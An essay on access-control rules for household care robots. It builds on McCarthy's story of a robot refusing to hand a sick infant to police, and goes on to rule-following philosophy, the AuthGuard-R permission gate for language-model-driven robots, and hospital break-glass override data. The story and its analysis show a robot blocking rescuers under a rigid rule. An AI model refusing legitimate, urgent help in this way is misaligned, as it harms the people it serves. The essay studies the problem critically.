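# When a care robot refuses to hand over an infant: authorisation rules and emergency rescue

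## How an authorisation rule can block a rescue

A care robot looks after people who cannot look after themselves, or helps their carers. If it cares for an infant, it needs a rule about who may pick the child up, give medicine or take the child out of the house. Most parents would want a strict rule, but the police officer, paramedic or neighbour who comes to save a child is usually a stranger to the household, and a strict rule keeps strangers away. No robot on the market in 2026 takes charge of an infant by itself, so there is no real case to examine. A computer scientist who spent decades studying how to write down rules for machines wrote a fictional case, which he worked out in more detail than is usual in fiction.

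### The robot in the street

*The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004) imagines a household robot holding a sick child on a city street while the police ask it to hand him over. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", began the story in February 2001, and the text is dated October 2004. The story is a satire set late in the 21st century, but it also contains a fairly careful program design.

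The story is set in an America with 11 million household robots. Congress has imposed a 25-year moratorium on childcare robots because it feared that children would come to regard them as persons. The robot R781 therefore has almost no programming for babies, beyond not injuring them and carrying them out of burning buildings, and it may look after one only in an emergency. Its owner, Eliza Rambo, is a single mother addicted to alcohol and crack. She has neglected her son Travis since birth. He is 23 months old, very small for his age, and has stopped taking his bottle. The robot's sensors show that his limbs are cold and his blood is dangerously acidic.

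The mother has told the robot more than once not to call child welfare. When it reports that the baby will die without human love, she tells it to love the baby itself. R781 then decides, by a numerical calculation that McCarthy prints as a log, to imitate a loving person. It wraps itself in a blanket, makes itself a doll's face and talks the way mothers talk to babies, and the baby, Travis, drinks. The mother finds the costume ridiculous. She kicks the robot and orders it to leave the apartment and take the baby with it, and it obeys.

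Outside, people see a large metal spider with a doll's head, holding a child, and they call the police. Officer Annie Oakes, the department's best shot, thinks she can disable the robot without hitting the baby. Captain James Farrel would rather talk first. He asks for the child, and R781 refuses: "I'm not allowed to let an unauthorized person touch the baby."

When someone from Child Welfare arrives, R781 tells the captain that it is not allowed to have contact with that agency. The official asks who gave that order, and the robot does not answer. When a policewoman asks the same question, R781 asks whether she is from Child Welfare too, and then answers her. A man from Robot Central, which programs the household robots, asks to download its memory, and it agrees at once. The download shows no malfunction. Oakes, who has calmed down and unloaded her gun, offers to take the baby, but R781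 refuses her as well because its mistress has not authorised anyone else to touch him.

The captain asks where the mistress is, but R781 will not say because that would violate her privacy. Farrel says the download will show it anyway. An official of the Personal Privacy Administration then arrives by remote-controlled robot and forbids him to look, though he may file a request. Oakes asks what happens to the baby in the meantime, and the official replies that this is not his affair.

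The impasse ends when Farrel stops making demands and asks the robot what can be done. R781 suggests that the police find a place where it can take the baby and care for him, and starts listing supplies. The captain interrupts and sends it off with a policewoman. Robot Central then convenes a committee, which meets before an online audience. A professor of paediatrics reports that the robot's records largely confirm its diagnosis, that Travis would have died without it, and that his chances are better if he stays with it for at least ten more days. The committee votes 10 to 5 to have R781 continue caring for Travis, but for no other baby. The spectators agree by 4 billion votes to 1 billion.

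The rest of the story covers lawsuits and merchandise. The mother goes through addiction treatment and childcare training at Child Welfare's insistence, marries her lawyer, and they take Travis back. Demand for childcare robots rises, and the law allows them five years later. R781 never hands the child to a rescuer in the story.

### What the robot checks

*Authorisation* is permission for a particular person to do a particular thing, which here means to touch, treat or take Travis. The *authoriser* is the person whose permission the robot treats as valid; for R781 that is the mother. *Authentication* is checking that people are who they claim to be. McCarthy's scene shows the difference between authentication and authorisation, which everyday speech tends to confuse. R781 infers from the policewoman's uniform that she is probably a police officer, and tells her so. It still refuses to hand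 over Travis, because nobody has given police officers permission to touch him. A captain who proved his rank beyond doubt would have got the same reply.

R781 follows a *default-deny rule*, under which the robot refuses everyone whom the authoriser has not expressly permitted. In McCarthy's story, the mother forbids the robot to contact Child Welfare but gives no order about who may hold her son, Travis. R781 treats her silence as a refusal. If anyone had asked her that afternoon, she might well have let the police hold him, given that she had just thrown him out.

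A request consists of a person *p*, an action *a* and an object *o*, which here is the child. The authoriser keeps a list *L* of permitted combinations. The robot grants the request if (*p*, *a*, *o*) is in *L*, and refuses it otherwise. Computers control access to files in much the same way.

In *Access Control Architecture of Assistive Robots for Physical Activity Wellbeing Data*, Zoughalian, Marchang and Di Nuovo (2024) describe a prototype of this kind of system for an assistive robot that holds a patient's activity records. The robot identifies the user and looks up what that user's role allows. It then checks whether the information is available, whether the circumstances fit and whether an exception applies, and records its decision in a log that others can audit. They tested it with a simulated nurse requesting a week of one user's active and sedentary minutes from a public Fitbit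 dataset. This is only an analogy for handing over an infant, because their system controls access to information. They point to separate work on physical access control for humanoid robots.

Captain Farrel's request can go through the same stages. He says he wants the baby, and R781 has to turn that into a combination it can look up: this man, handover, Travis. (*Handover* means giving up physical control of the infant, as distinct from letting someone examine or treat the child where he is.) Next the robot estimates who is asking, and the uniform suggests police. It then searches for an entry that lets this man, or police officers in general, take Travis, finds none and refuses. Farrel can show a badge, fetch his chief or repeat the request, but this only sharpens the robot's estimate of *p*. Explaining that the child is ill doesn't change the result, because the combination contains a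 person, an action and an object but no place for a reason.

A rule's effect also depends on how finely the authoriser divides up actions. R781's rule covers touching, so it would turn away a doctor who only wanted to feel the boy's forehead, just as it turns away a man who wants to carry him off. A more detailed rule might let a paramedic treat the boy but not take him. In the story, a paediatrician assesses Travis without touching him, using sensor readings downloaded from the robot. R781 applied a quite different standard to that download. It would not let a uniformed captain touch the child's hand, but it opened its whole memory to a man who named his employer and a channel number, with no further check that McCarthy mentions.

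### Four ways of keeping a rescuer out

A default-deny rule can fail a child because the list has a gap, because of a problem with the authoriser, because something can't be proved, or because another rule hides the facts. These problems need separate treatment, since fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

The most obvious problem is that the list of authorised people can leave out a rescuer. A parent writing the list on a quiet day thinks of grandparents and the regular sitter, but in an emergency, whoever is nearest comes to help. In the story, Farrel and Oakes come, and neither is on the list. Authorising all police officers would have resolved that encounter, but it would not help a neighbour who smells smoke and comes up the stairs. Even someone on the list can be refused in some circumstances. Zoughalian and colleagues describe a nurse whose role allows her to see a patient's heart-rate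 data but who asks for it outside her working hours, and their robot must refuse. They hold that if someone has called her in for an emergency visit, the robot must give her access under an exception written into the policy beforehand. They leave to future work how the robot would recognise that the visit is exceptional, which is most of the problem when a child is in danger.

A missing entry would matter less if somebody could add it on the spot, but only the authoriser can do that, and he or she has to be reachable, conscious and on the child's side. Suppose a father has a stroke while alone at home with a baby and a care robot. The ambulance crew wants to take the baby to the hospital too, but the only person who can give permission is too ill to do so. A healthy father might also be unreachable because he is on an aeroplane with his phone off. McCarthy chose the worst case, in which the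 authoriser is the danger. Travis is dying of neglect by his mother, Eliza Rambo, and R781 still requires her permission. The robot also obeys her ban on Child Welfare, which shuts out the one agency whose job is to step in against her. She remains the authoriser throughout the story, despite months of neglect and even after putting the child out on the street.

Research on home robots has begun to consider that an authorised person may be hostile. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas et al., 2025) lists tampering with information by someone with legitimate access among the risks of a family healthcare robot, and cites domestic abuse as an example. Its experiment tested a milder situation. In a video shown to 176 people, a robot announces at 4 pm that it is time for a user's medicine, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. Viewers were asked what they would do and what had probably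 gone wrong. When the robot explained itself and showed its records, 35% thought the most likely cause was that another person had changed the entry, compared with under 5% when it gave no explanation. Most viewers still chose the robot's time (113), while 53 trusted the user's memory.

An online study with scripted videos about a pill provides only limited evidence about rescues, but a similar problem could arise with an access list instead of a medicine schedule. If a partner deletes the grandmother's name from the list one evening, that changes who can rescue the child the next morning. When the robot tells the grandmother that she has no permission, she may simply believe it.

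Even with a good list, the robot may be unable to confirm that a rescuer is on it. Suppose the parents have authorised paramedics to treat the child and take him to hospital. The robot must still decide whether the woman at the door is a paramedic. She may be an off-duty nurse in running clothes, whom the entry may not cover anyway, or she may carry a genuine card that the robot cannot verify because the network is down. Either way, the robot keeps the child, as it would if she had no entry. R781 decides only that the policewoman is "probably" one, and McCarthy never says how probable would have been enough, because the list had no entry for the police and the question did not arise. R781 requires far less proof on another point. It may not repeat the mother's swearing in front of ladies, but it accepts the officers' word that they are police and not ladies.

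The story's second rule, on privacy, makes the first harder to satisfy. Only the mother can permit anyone to touch Travis, and the robot may not tell anyone where she is. The police could go and ask her if they knew where she was, or take the child if they did not need her permission. With both rules in force, their only lawful next step is to submit the privacy official's request form, and he does not say how long a decision takes.

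The privacy rule is the most obstructive of several that hinder R781 in the scene. The robot also may not speak to Child Welfare or comment on human motives, and it hesitates to play the recording of its mistress, the best evidence of what has happened, because it contains swearing. In McCarthy's story, the swearing rule came from a House-Senate committee compromise that nobody has since been able to explain. The other rules may each have had a respectable origin, but nobody had tested them all together in a situation like this one, on a street with a sick child. The deadlock over the mother's whereabouts ends only when hackers working for a newspaper find her and the paper publishes the information. By then, the robot has left with the policewoman and Travis has somewhere to sleep.

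The same problem can arise in a simpler case. A toddler swallows something from the bathroom cabinet, and the paramedic asks the robot what was in the bottle. The robot saw the label, but the parents have reasonably told it not to discuss the family's medicines with visitors, so it won't answer. The paramedic may have permission to treat the child but still can't find out what to treat him for.

### A refusal that did no harm

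R781's refusal to hand Travis to Captain Farrel kept the boy in the place that was best for him, though a quick reader will probably see the familiar machine that endangers a child by following its orders to the letter. If the robot had handed him over at the first request, he would most likely have gone to a child welfare centre. In the paediatrician's opinion, even the best of those would have held and rocked him much less than he needed. He had survived partly because R781 carried him for hours.

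The authorisation rule took no account of the boy's condition, which is a reason to doubt that it was a good rule. When the police asked about the costume, R781 told them that the baby had drunk his bottle and gone to sleep, and that his vital signs had improved. Yet when Oakes offered to take him, the robot refused on the grounds that its mistress had not authorised her. A little later, when Farrel asked what could be done, it said that the boy could not stay outdoors and needed clothes, formula and vitamins. R781 had facts about the child's welfare and could reason from them, but its check on who may touch the baby used neither.

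If Travis had needed a hospital drip within the hour for his acidic blood, and the woman asking for him had been a paramedic, R781 would still have refused in the same words, because the mother had authorised nobody. The robot gives the same answer under this rule whether refusing saves the child or kills him, so the rule deserves no credit when it happens to save him.

Travis was also lucky that Farrel was patient. Three million of the people watching wanted the police to shoot the robot immediately, and Oakes had considered something similar before anyone had spoken to R781. Each refusal ruled out one more peaceful way to get the child, but force could still be used against the robot carrying him. Travis's good care also depended on how his mother happened to phrase an order. Robot Central told the committee that only her sarcastic order to love the baby had tipped R781 into imitating a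 parent, and that the robot would drop him "like a hot potato" once it calculated that he could barely survive without it. The committee therefore had to vote on an explicit instruction to continue.

Because the committee voted to leave Travis where he was, it never found out whether R781 would have handed him over on its instruction. McCarthy leaves the question open, but R781 might have complied, since Robot Central could evidently give it orders without the mother's approval.

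### What robots can do near infants in late 2026

No robot like R781 exists yet. In *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远* (潘 and 赵, 2026), a Xinhua report from August's World Robot Conference in Beijing, a developer says that robots for children mostly teach, play and keep company. Engineers there also said that present machines cannot look after old people who can no longer care for themselves, and serve mainly to monitor, remind and call for help. Devices designed for baby care are simpler. People's Daily's *China's domestic service sector embraces robots, AI* describes a sensor that clips to a newborn's nappy and buzzes the caregiver's wristband. *Robotic capabilities framework* (2025) sketches a hospital machine that portions and warms breast milk and then alerts a nurse. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) recommends that family robots take a more protective role while children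 are small, though the robots it discusses are meant to help family members keep in touch. The newest candidate for childcare is a humanoid from the company Faraday Future, which sang to children in a Brooklyn park. According to International Business Times UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC*, the company is exploring childcare as a future use, and its chief technology officer was steering the robot with a small remote control.

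General household robots are quickly getting better at chores. The Californian company Figure reported in September that its humanoid had tidied up toys, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes new to it. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that it fully succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, with half-finished jobs counted as failures. These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. The result is striking for a robot in an unfamiliar house, but the success rate is too low for childcare. The Chinese firm GigaAI has built a two-armed home robot, the SeeLight S1, with sensors that are meant to freeze it the moment it touches a child or a pet, as Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* reports. This is a sensible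 precaution for a machine that chops vegetables, but it would also prevent the robot from carrying a child.

NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from the company 1X, is the home robot whose access rules are easiest to inspect. 1X's product page, *NEO*, promises basic autonomy for household jobs, with a remote human expert for tasks the robot has not learned, and lists no infant care. The robot's stated carrying capacity of 55 pounds, about twice the weight of an ordinary two-year-old, is enough for an infant, but reliability is a bigger problem. Fortune (2026) notes that NEO sometimes falls over and that a human operator was behind every task in one reporter's trial.

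NEO already has authorisation rules. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the remote expert cannot connect at will: the owner has to schedule the session and then admit the expert by voice or phone. The owner can also mark rooms, such as a bathroom, as off limits so that a stranger cannot look round them through the robot's cameras. NEO then will not enter the bathroom to clean it, even when working alone. This is a small, real case of a rule written to protect privacy getting in the way of another task, though so far the only harm is an uncleaned bathroom. 1X gives "Get the door" as an example of a job for the robot, and a robot that does this job will meet paramedics at the door some years before anyone trusts it to hold a baby.

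## The case for refusing everyone not authorised

The easiest rule to write for a robot that answers the front door is default-deny, which means refusing anyone not authorised, as R781 refused Captain Farrel in McCarthy's story. A defender of this rule can admit that R781 makes it look obtuse, and even that it will some day keep out a real rescuer. The defender claims that infants will still come to less harm overall with a robot that never makes exceptions than with one that decides case by case at the door.

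### Why a parent might want an unpersuadable robot

A six-year-old can say that the man at the door is not her uncle, or scream when he takes her arm, but a four-month-old baby will usually go quietly to anyone who holds him comfortably. He can't describe the person afterwards either, so when the parents are out, the robot's check is the only one in the house.

A wrong handover may also be impossible to undo. If the robot wrongly refuses a grandmother, she can phone the parents and have the baby half an hour later. Abductors are rare, but if the robot gives the baby to one, nobody may get a chance to correct the mistake. So when the robot is unsure, it should prefer the mistake that someone can still correct. Much of the strict view's appeal comes from this comparison, which holds only if the baby is safe where he is for that half hour.

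A robot that hands over a child to anyone with a good enough reason protects the child mainly from people who are unpersuasive. An impostor can rehearse, while an honest paramedic will give her reason once, and perhaps badly, because she is in a hurry. Household robots of the same model also run much the same software, so a story that works on one will probably work on the rest, which isn't true of babysitters.

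Parents also need to know what the robot will do in the afternoon when they decide in the morning whether to leave the baby with it. They can plan around a robot that will hand the baby only to four named people, but not around one that will do whatever seems best, even if its judgement is excellent. This matters especially to a mother hiding from a violent ex-husband, because he knows the family and can guess which story would persuade the robot to give him the baby.

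All this supports a firm rule, but it doesn't yet explain why the robot should follow the rule when it can see that the rule gives the wrong answer. The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Frederick Schauer have offered explanations, though neither was writing about robots.

### Raz: some reasons don't count

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argued that people do not always decide by weighing every reason. Some reasons, which he called *exclusionary reasons*, are reasons not to act on other reasons. One of his examples is Colin, who has promised his wife that in decisions about their son's education he will consider only the boy's interests. The fees at a school Colin is considering would prevent him from giving up his job to write a book. That is a good reason against the school and might be decisive if he weighed it, but his promise means he may not act on it.

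Raz thought that orders from a legitimate authority work similarly. Himma (2007) summarises this "preemption thesis" in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* as the claim that authoritative directives purport to "replace the subject's judgments about what she should do". On this view, an order is more than another consideration to weigh.

Captain Farrel has good reasons for wanting to take Travis. The boy is ill, a city street is no place for him, and looking after endangered children is part of police work. R781 already knows most of this. If the rule about unauthorised people is exclusionary, the robot may accept all these reasons and still not act on them when deciding who takes the child. The rule would exclude only reasons for handing Travis to someone unauthorised. *The Service Conception* notes that Raz later made clear that a directive does not exclude reasons for doing what it requires,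 so R781 could also keep hold of Travis because he was asleep and improving.

Philosophers still disagree about whether excluding a consideration achieves anything that giving the opposing rule a very heavy weight would not. For a robot, the difference matters. Suppose a designer gives the rule a weight of 100 and lets the robot hand over the child whenever it estimates the benefit to him at more than 100. Farrel could get the child by presenting a case the robot values at 101, but a kidnapper could do the same by inventing a serious enough illness. If the designer makes the rule a fixed constraint instead, the robot refuses anyone unauthorised, however large the estimated benefit. McCarthy's fictional robot uses both methods. It compares numbers when deciding whether to imitate a loving parent, but not when Farrel asks for the boy.

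Raz only partly supports the strict view, because he attached conditions to authority. The best known is the *normal justification thesis*. In *The Service Conception*, it requires that someone "would conform better to the reasons that apply to her" by being guided by the authority's commands than by not being guided by them. A robot may have no reasons of its own in Raz's sense, so for a care robot the test has to be about results, namely whether the child fares better when the robot follows the parent's orders. Most parents' orders probably pass, because parents know about the allergy and the ex-husband and the robot may not. Eliza Rambo's orders plainly fail, since Travis was dying under them.

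The mother's control over the list of authorised people fails Raz's test, even if the ban on unauthorised people passes it. She gave no order about who could hold Travis, so the ban must have come with the robot, whose designers had millions of homes to consider. A defender can fairly argue that the ban could pass the test across all those homes and still go wrong in hers. But this doesn't justify the arrangement, because the ban lets her decide who is on the list.

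The title of Himma's article continues "Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do", an objection to basing authority on superior judgement that also lends the strict view some support. A paramedic knows far more than most parents about an infant's airway. That is a reason to listen to her, but it takes further argument to show that she may take the infant away.

### Schauer: a rule has to be wrong sometimes

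*Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) starts from the way rules generalise. A restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out dogs that would annoy nobody, and *under-inclusive* because it doesn't cover many other things that annoy customers. If the waiter admits every dog that looks well behaved, he has stopped applying the ban and is deciding each time whether the animal will annoy customers, as he could have done if there were no ban.

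Schauer concludes that a rule makes a difference only if people follow it in some cases where it gives the wrong result. He calls a generalisation that people treat this way *entrenched*. DeCew, reviewing his book, explains that such a generalisation controls the decision even when a "recalcitrant experience" conflicts with the generalisation's purpose.

The purpose of R781's rule is presumably to keep Travis away from people who would harm him. Captain Farrel wouldn't harm him, so refusing Farrel does not serve that purpose, and the rule is over-inclusive. Schauer calls such a case a recalcitrant experience. The rule is also under-inclusive, which is more serious, because the person who has done Travis the most harm is the one whose permission counts. On Schauer's account, a robot that let Farrel in because he was obviously harmless would have no rule about unauthorised people. It would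 have a policy of admitting anyone who seemed harmless, including a competent impostor.

Schauer's case for being bound by rules is largely about power, because rules settle who gets to decide. In *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, a comment on Schauer's work, Gavison (1991) agrees that an important function of rules is to limit powers and divide responsibility. This reasoning supports a strict rule for the care robot. The rule lets parents decide who should hold their baby, without assuming they are always right, and keeps the robot from gradually taking over that decision through a series of sensible exceptions.

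In *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, Rocchè connects the two philosophers by treating both obedience to authority and decision by rule as indirect strategies, in which someone can get closer to a goal by not consulting it on each occasion. A robot with the strict rule doesn't consider what would be best for the child in each case, and the hope is that children do better as a result. But such a strategy is justified only by its results across all cases, including those where the robot turned rescuers away, and nobody has such results for robots and infants. Philosophical argument can establish that following a rule may be reasonable even when it gives the wrong answer, but not that this particular rule does enough good to justify its errors.

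### Safety and permission as two separate checks

Engineers have reached a similar position through more practical work. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) designed a check for robots that take their plans from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Their premise is that an action can be harmless even if the user never approved it. They give the example of a delivery robot with permission to take a parcel to Room 101. It could take the parcel to Room 103 without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit, but it would not have permission to make that delivery.

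Their design therefore has two gates. The user approves and digitally signs a structured description of the job, which lists the robot, the permitted actions, the objects, the places, the limits and when permission expires. The authorisation gate compares every proposed action with that description, using fixed checks rather than a language model. A separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only when both gates approve.

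Chepuri and Srivastava do not discuss infants, but the scheme carries over easily:

| Proposed action | Safe? | Authorised? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the baby to his grandmother, who is on the list and sitting on the sofa | Yes | Yes | Hands him over |
| Hand him to the same grandmother when she is too drunk to stand | No | Yes | Refuses |
| Hand him to a drunken stranger | No | No | Refuses |
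| Hand him to a sober, competent paramedic who is not on the list | Yes | No | Refuses |

The drunken grandmother shows why a list of authorised people is not enough by itself. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that an authorised command to a robot is not necessarily safe. The second gate also makes the robot refuse the paramedic, even though giving her the infant would be safe. This is not a malfunction, because the design is meant to stop even safe actions if nobody has authorised them.

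The gates also implement Raz's exclusion in software. The language model can propose an action but can't grant itself permission for it. What the robot sees or hears can inform its plans, but only a newly signed instruction can change what it may do. Farrel's uniform and arguments would count as observations, so they couldn't change the robot's permissions. In a preliminary test without a physical robot, the authorisation gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models proposed.

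That is a good result for enforcement, which is all the gate offers. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that it will apply a badly written policy as faithfully as a good one. In an early run, the policy left out an intended condition about low battery, and the gate approved a return to base that it should have stopped. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A parent who forgets to list the ambulance service makes the opposite mistake, because the robot would then refuse a handover it should allow, and the parent might not discover the omission until an emergency.

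Zoughalian and colleagues, whose robot turns away a nurse outside her working hours, warn that authorising someone once and never checking again gives intruders a way in. AuthGuard-R's permissions expire for a similar reason. A babysitter's permission might reasonably end at midnight. If the parents' train is late and their phones are dead, she is no longer authorised at five past twelve, even if the baby is crying.

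AuthGuard-R is also *fail-closed*, which means that it refuses when something goes wrong, such as an expired permission, a missing field or an error in the checking program. Chepuri and Srivastava see the danger in this and suggest a small set of actions that the robot may always take in an emergency, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe place or calling for human help. Their examples do not include handing what it is carrying to the human who arrives.

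A more fundamental gap is that both gates check only the actions the robot proposes to take. If they reject every proposal, the robot carries on as it was, with no check on whether that is safe. This matters more for a baby than for a parcel. Tsai and colleagues come close to this problem when they insist that a robot must also be safe while it refuses. A robot that abandons an errand while gripping a full container still has to put the container down somewhere. Likewise, a robot that has refused to hand over a baby is still holding him and has to be able to look after him.

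### What nurseries do

Nurseries already use default-deny lists. England's statutory framework for early years providers allows a nursery to release a child only to people the parent has told it about. If an unknown aunt comes to collect a child, the nursery worker keeps the child and phones the mother. Few parents would prefer the worker to decide for herself whether to trust the aunt. Supporters of the strict view can fairly cite this as evidence that sensible people want such a rule for small children, even though it must sometimes inconvenience a real aunt.

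The nursery rule is narrower than R781's, however, because it governs only who takes the child away at the end of the day. It doesn't forbid a stranger to touch him, and no nursery manager would read it as a reason to keep an ambulance crew from a sick baby. For emergencies, the framework separately requires someone with a current paediatric first-aid certificate to be on the premises whenever children are there, so someone can help a baby who stops breathing without releasing him to anyone. Under the Children Act 1989, a police officer in England can also remove a child, whoever the parents have named, if the officer has reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm.

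A nursery's refusal therefore does little harm, because the child stays with trained adults who can feed him, comfort him and give first aid while someone checks whether the aunt is authorised. A robot's refusal does as little harm only if the robot can also do those things and there is a lawful way to override the refusal when necessary.

### The parent unconscious, the infant not breathing

Suppose a mother collapses while the robot is holding her five-month-old son, and the boy stops breathing. The robot detects both events and calls an ambulance, which it is always allowed to do. The crew arrives within minutes and asks for the baby. They aren't on the list of authorised people, and only the mother could add them, so the robot refuses to hand him over.

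The case for the strict rule looks weaker in this kitchen, where the baby has stopped breathing. He can't identify a rescuer or cry for one. A wrong handover might be irreversible, but a wrong refusal becomes irreversible much sooner. The grandmother no longer has half an hour to ring the parents. The worry that someone could talk the robot into a handover hardly applies either, because the robot detected the emergency itself. Predictability still has some value, but a parent could just as easily know in advance that the robot will give way when a baby stops breathing.

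Neither Schauer's argument nor Raz's requires a robot to keep holding a dying child. Schauer did say that a rule must sometimes give the wrong result, and a determined defender could accept the child's death as one of those times. But he did not hold that a rule must defeat every opposing consideration, however grave. A rule can stay entrenched against ordinary inconveniences and still give way to a catastrophe. Raz's exclusionary reasons likewise exclude some reasons and can leave others to be considered. Colin's promise keeps his book out of the decision about the school, but he could still consider the news that the school was on fire.

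The better strict reply is that the parents should have put the right people on the list, which would prevent many bad refusals. They could authorise ambulance crews as a group, with one entry for treating the baby and another for taking him to hospital. They could also name several authorisers, so that the robot still has someone to ask if one of them collapses. AuthGuard-R already allows for several approvers and requires more of them for riskier actions, though the number for an infant needs some thought. If both parents must approve a handover, a hostile parent can't give the baby away alone, but a rescue is blocked if either parent is unconscious. If any one of four relatives can approve it, a rescue is easier, but a single hostile relative could give the baby away.

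Authorising rescuers in advance has two limits. If parents list "paramedics", the robot must confirm that a stranger is one, and the strict rule was attractive partly because it spared the robot such judgements. A list of names could still avoid them, but no parent can find out beforehand the name of every paramedic who might be on shift.

The other problem is that the ambulance may come too late. A baby who has stopped breathing needs help from whoever is nearest, perhaps a courier who once took a first-aid course. The parents could authorise every such person only by writing "anyone", which abolishes the rule, or "anyone, while the baby is not breathing". The second is sensible, but it makes permission depend on the baby's condition as well as on who is asking, so it is an exception to the rule of refusing everyone not authorised.

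## The case for emergency exceptions written in advance

An *emergency override* is an exception, written in advance, that lets a person bypass the normal rule in an emergency and records the use. One example is a rule that lets anyone take the baby while he isn't breathing. The parents or the designers have already decided what counts as an emergency and what it permits, so the robot only has to detect that the conditions hold. This keeps much of the strict rule's appeal, because parents can read the exception before they leave the house and nobody at the door can persuade the robot to make a new one.

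Hospitals have let staff override access restrictions on patient records for about two decades, and researchers have studied how staff use these overrides. Opening a record differs from handing over an infant, so this evidence is only an analogy, but it shows how people behave once they have an emergency exception.

### How hospital staff get past a refusal

*Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* explains that the term "break-glass" access comes from fire alarms that people pull after breaking the glass. The federal security rule for health records, 45 CFR 164.312, requires American hospitals to have some such procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, but lets them choose the method.

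Suppose an emergency doctor needs the record of an unconscious man she has never treated. The system refuses her request because nothing connects her to him, but it offers an override and warns that someone may review its use. She declares an emergency, gives a reason and gets temporary access. The system logs what she opens and may alert a supervisor, and someone later reviews whether she had good cause. As Alley explains in *Epic's Break the Glass function* (2023), staff at the US hospital Salem Health have to attest and select a reason before they enter a confidential patient's record. The system then does not prompt them again for that patient for seven days.

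*Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) reports that most published designs either had no override or had one that opened everything. It presents a limited override that covers medical devices as well as records. In its worked example, only a nurse or physician assigned to the patient may normally change a device's flow rate. If the system refuses another clinician, she can declare an emergency, and the system then evaluates her request again under a separate emergency policy.

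That policy limits the override to one patient and ends it when a clinician declares the emergency over, because a fixed time limit might cut off access in the middle of treatment. Some refusals stand even in an emergency, including any refusal to let someone change the access rules. Tasali and colleagues also describe a large US health group whose primary care doctors cannot use the override to open records from a federally funded substance-abuse clinic.

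The researchers' design also lets the clinician in when the system can't keep a proper log, for instance because the network is overloaded. The system then moves from a "controlled" emergency to an "uncontrolled" one, and it can return to normal only after an audit that is at least partly manual. The researchers checked a sample policy by formal methods, which can show that the rules are consistent, but left building the system and testing its performance for later.

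A care robot could borrow most of this. An override for a baby who has stopped breathing should cover only that baby, not his twin in the next room. A paramedic who uses it to treat him should not be able to add herself to the parents' list or delete the recording. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) narrows the hospital version further by requiring verified evidence of the emergency and releasing only the relevant records. Under a similar rule, a robot that had verified that a baby was choking would let someone clear his airway but not take him away.

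Later review is harder to rely on with a household robot than in a hospital. The emergency doctor had already logged in, so the hospital knew who she was and could discipline or dismiss her. Her override relaxed authorisation but left authentication in place. A household robot encounters strangers, and the threat of later review does little to deter someone the robot has not identified.

### Whether the exception became routine

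Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. In one month, staff used them to open about 54% of 99,352 patients' records, and 43% of the 12,258 users did so at least once. The log contained more than 295,000 uses. Many of the reasons given were ready-made or uninformative, so Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to search the log for misuse.

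Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists see genetic reports. In May 2009 a hospital in Porto began to enforce this, but allowed everyone else to override the restriction after seeing a warning. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (2013), counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the group up to the end of 2012. Users went ahead in 3,071 of them (55%) and gave up after reading the warning in the other 45%.

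Some of that 45% was probably snooping prevented, but 93% of those who gave up just closed the browser, and Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether they had no need of the report, mistook the warning for an error or meant to try again. If someone backed off after a care robot's warning, the reason could be just as unclear. The warning might have deterred an inquisitive visitor, or a neighbour who would have saved the child but was worried about getting into trouble.

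Users claimed urgency in 40% of the overrides. In another 27% they selected the reason that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group, and one heavy user selected it for all 131 of their overrides. Among those who wrote their own reason, about half said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Many of these people were probably doing ordinary work that the list did not allow for. Monthly attempts by all users rose from about 55 before the override was introduced to 144 afterwards, but the number of genetic reports grew slightly faster, from 2,875 to 7,774, so the rise need not mean that staff had become more careless.

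Australia recorded few emergency overrides of its national health records in 2022, but most patients had never restricted access to their records, so clinicians seldom met a barrier to override. OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access*, a 2024 assessment by the country's privacy regulator, reports 6,557 emergency accesses that year. The system held over 23.7 million records by the time of the assessment, which works out to roughly one override a year for every 3,600 records.

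The regulator, OAIC, chose 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the override in 2022 according to the national log, and 272 replied at least in part. Of the 222 that answered a question about their own use, 145 (65%) said they had not used it that year. Only 28% of respondents said they recorded each use, and fewer than 13% said they reviewed the access logs. Over 63% chose no reason that matched the legal definition of an emergency, but that figure appears to include the 31% who said the question didn't apply because they never used the override. Still, 65 respondents said they used it when the patient had consented, which is a different situation from an emergency, and OAIC saw a need to explain that a forgotten access code is not an emergency either.

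The exception became routine in Norway and common in Porto. It stayed rare in Australia, but many of the organisations using it didn't know they were. None of these studies shows how often an override saved a patient, so they can't show whether the exception was worth having. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, treats heavy use as a fault in the normal rules and recommends changing them to fit how care is actually given. Parents can do the same by adding a neighbour to the list of authorised people if the robot's emergency exception admits her every week.

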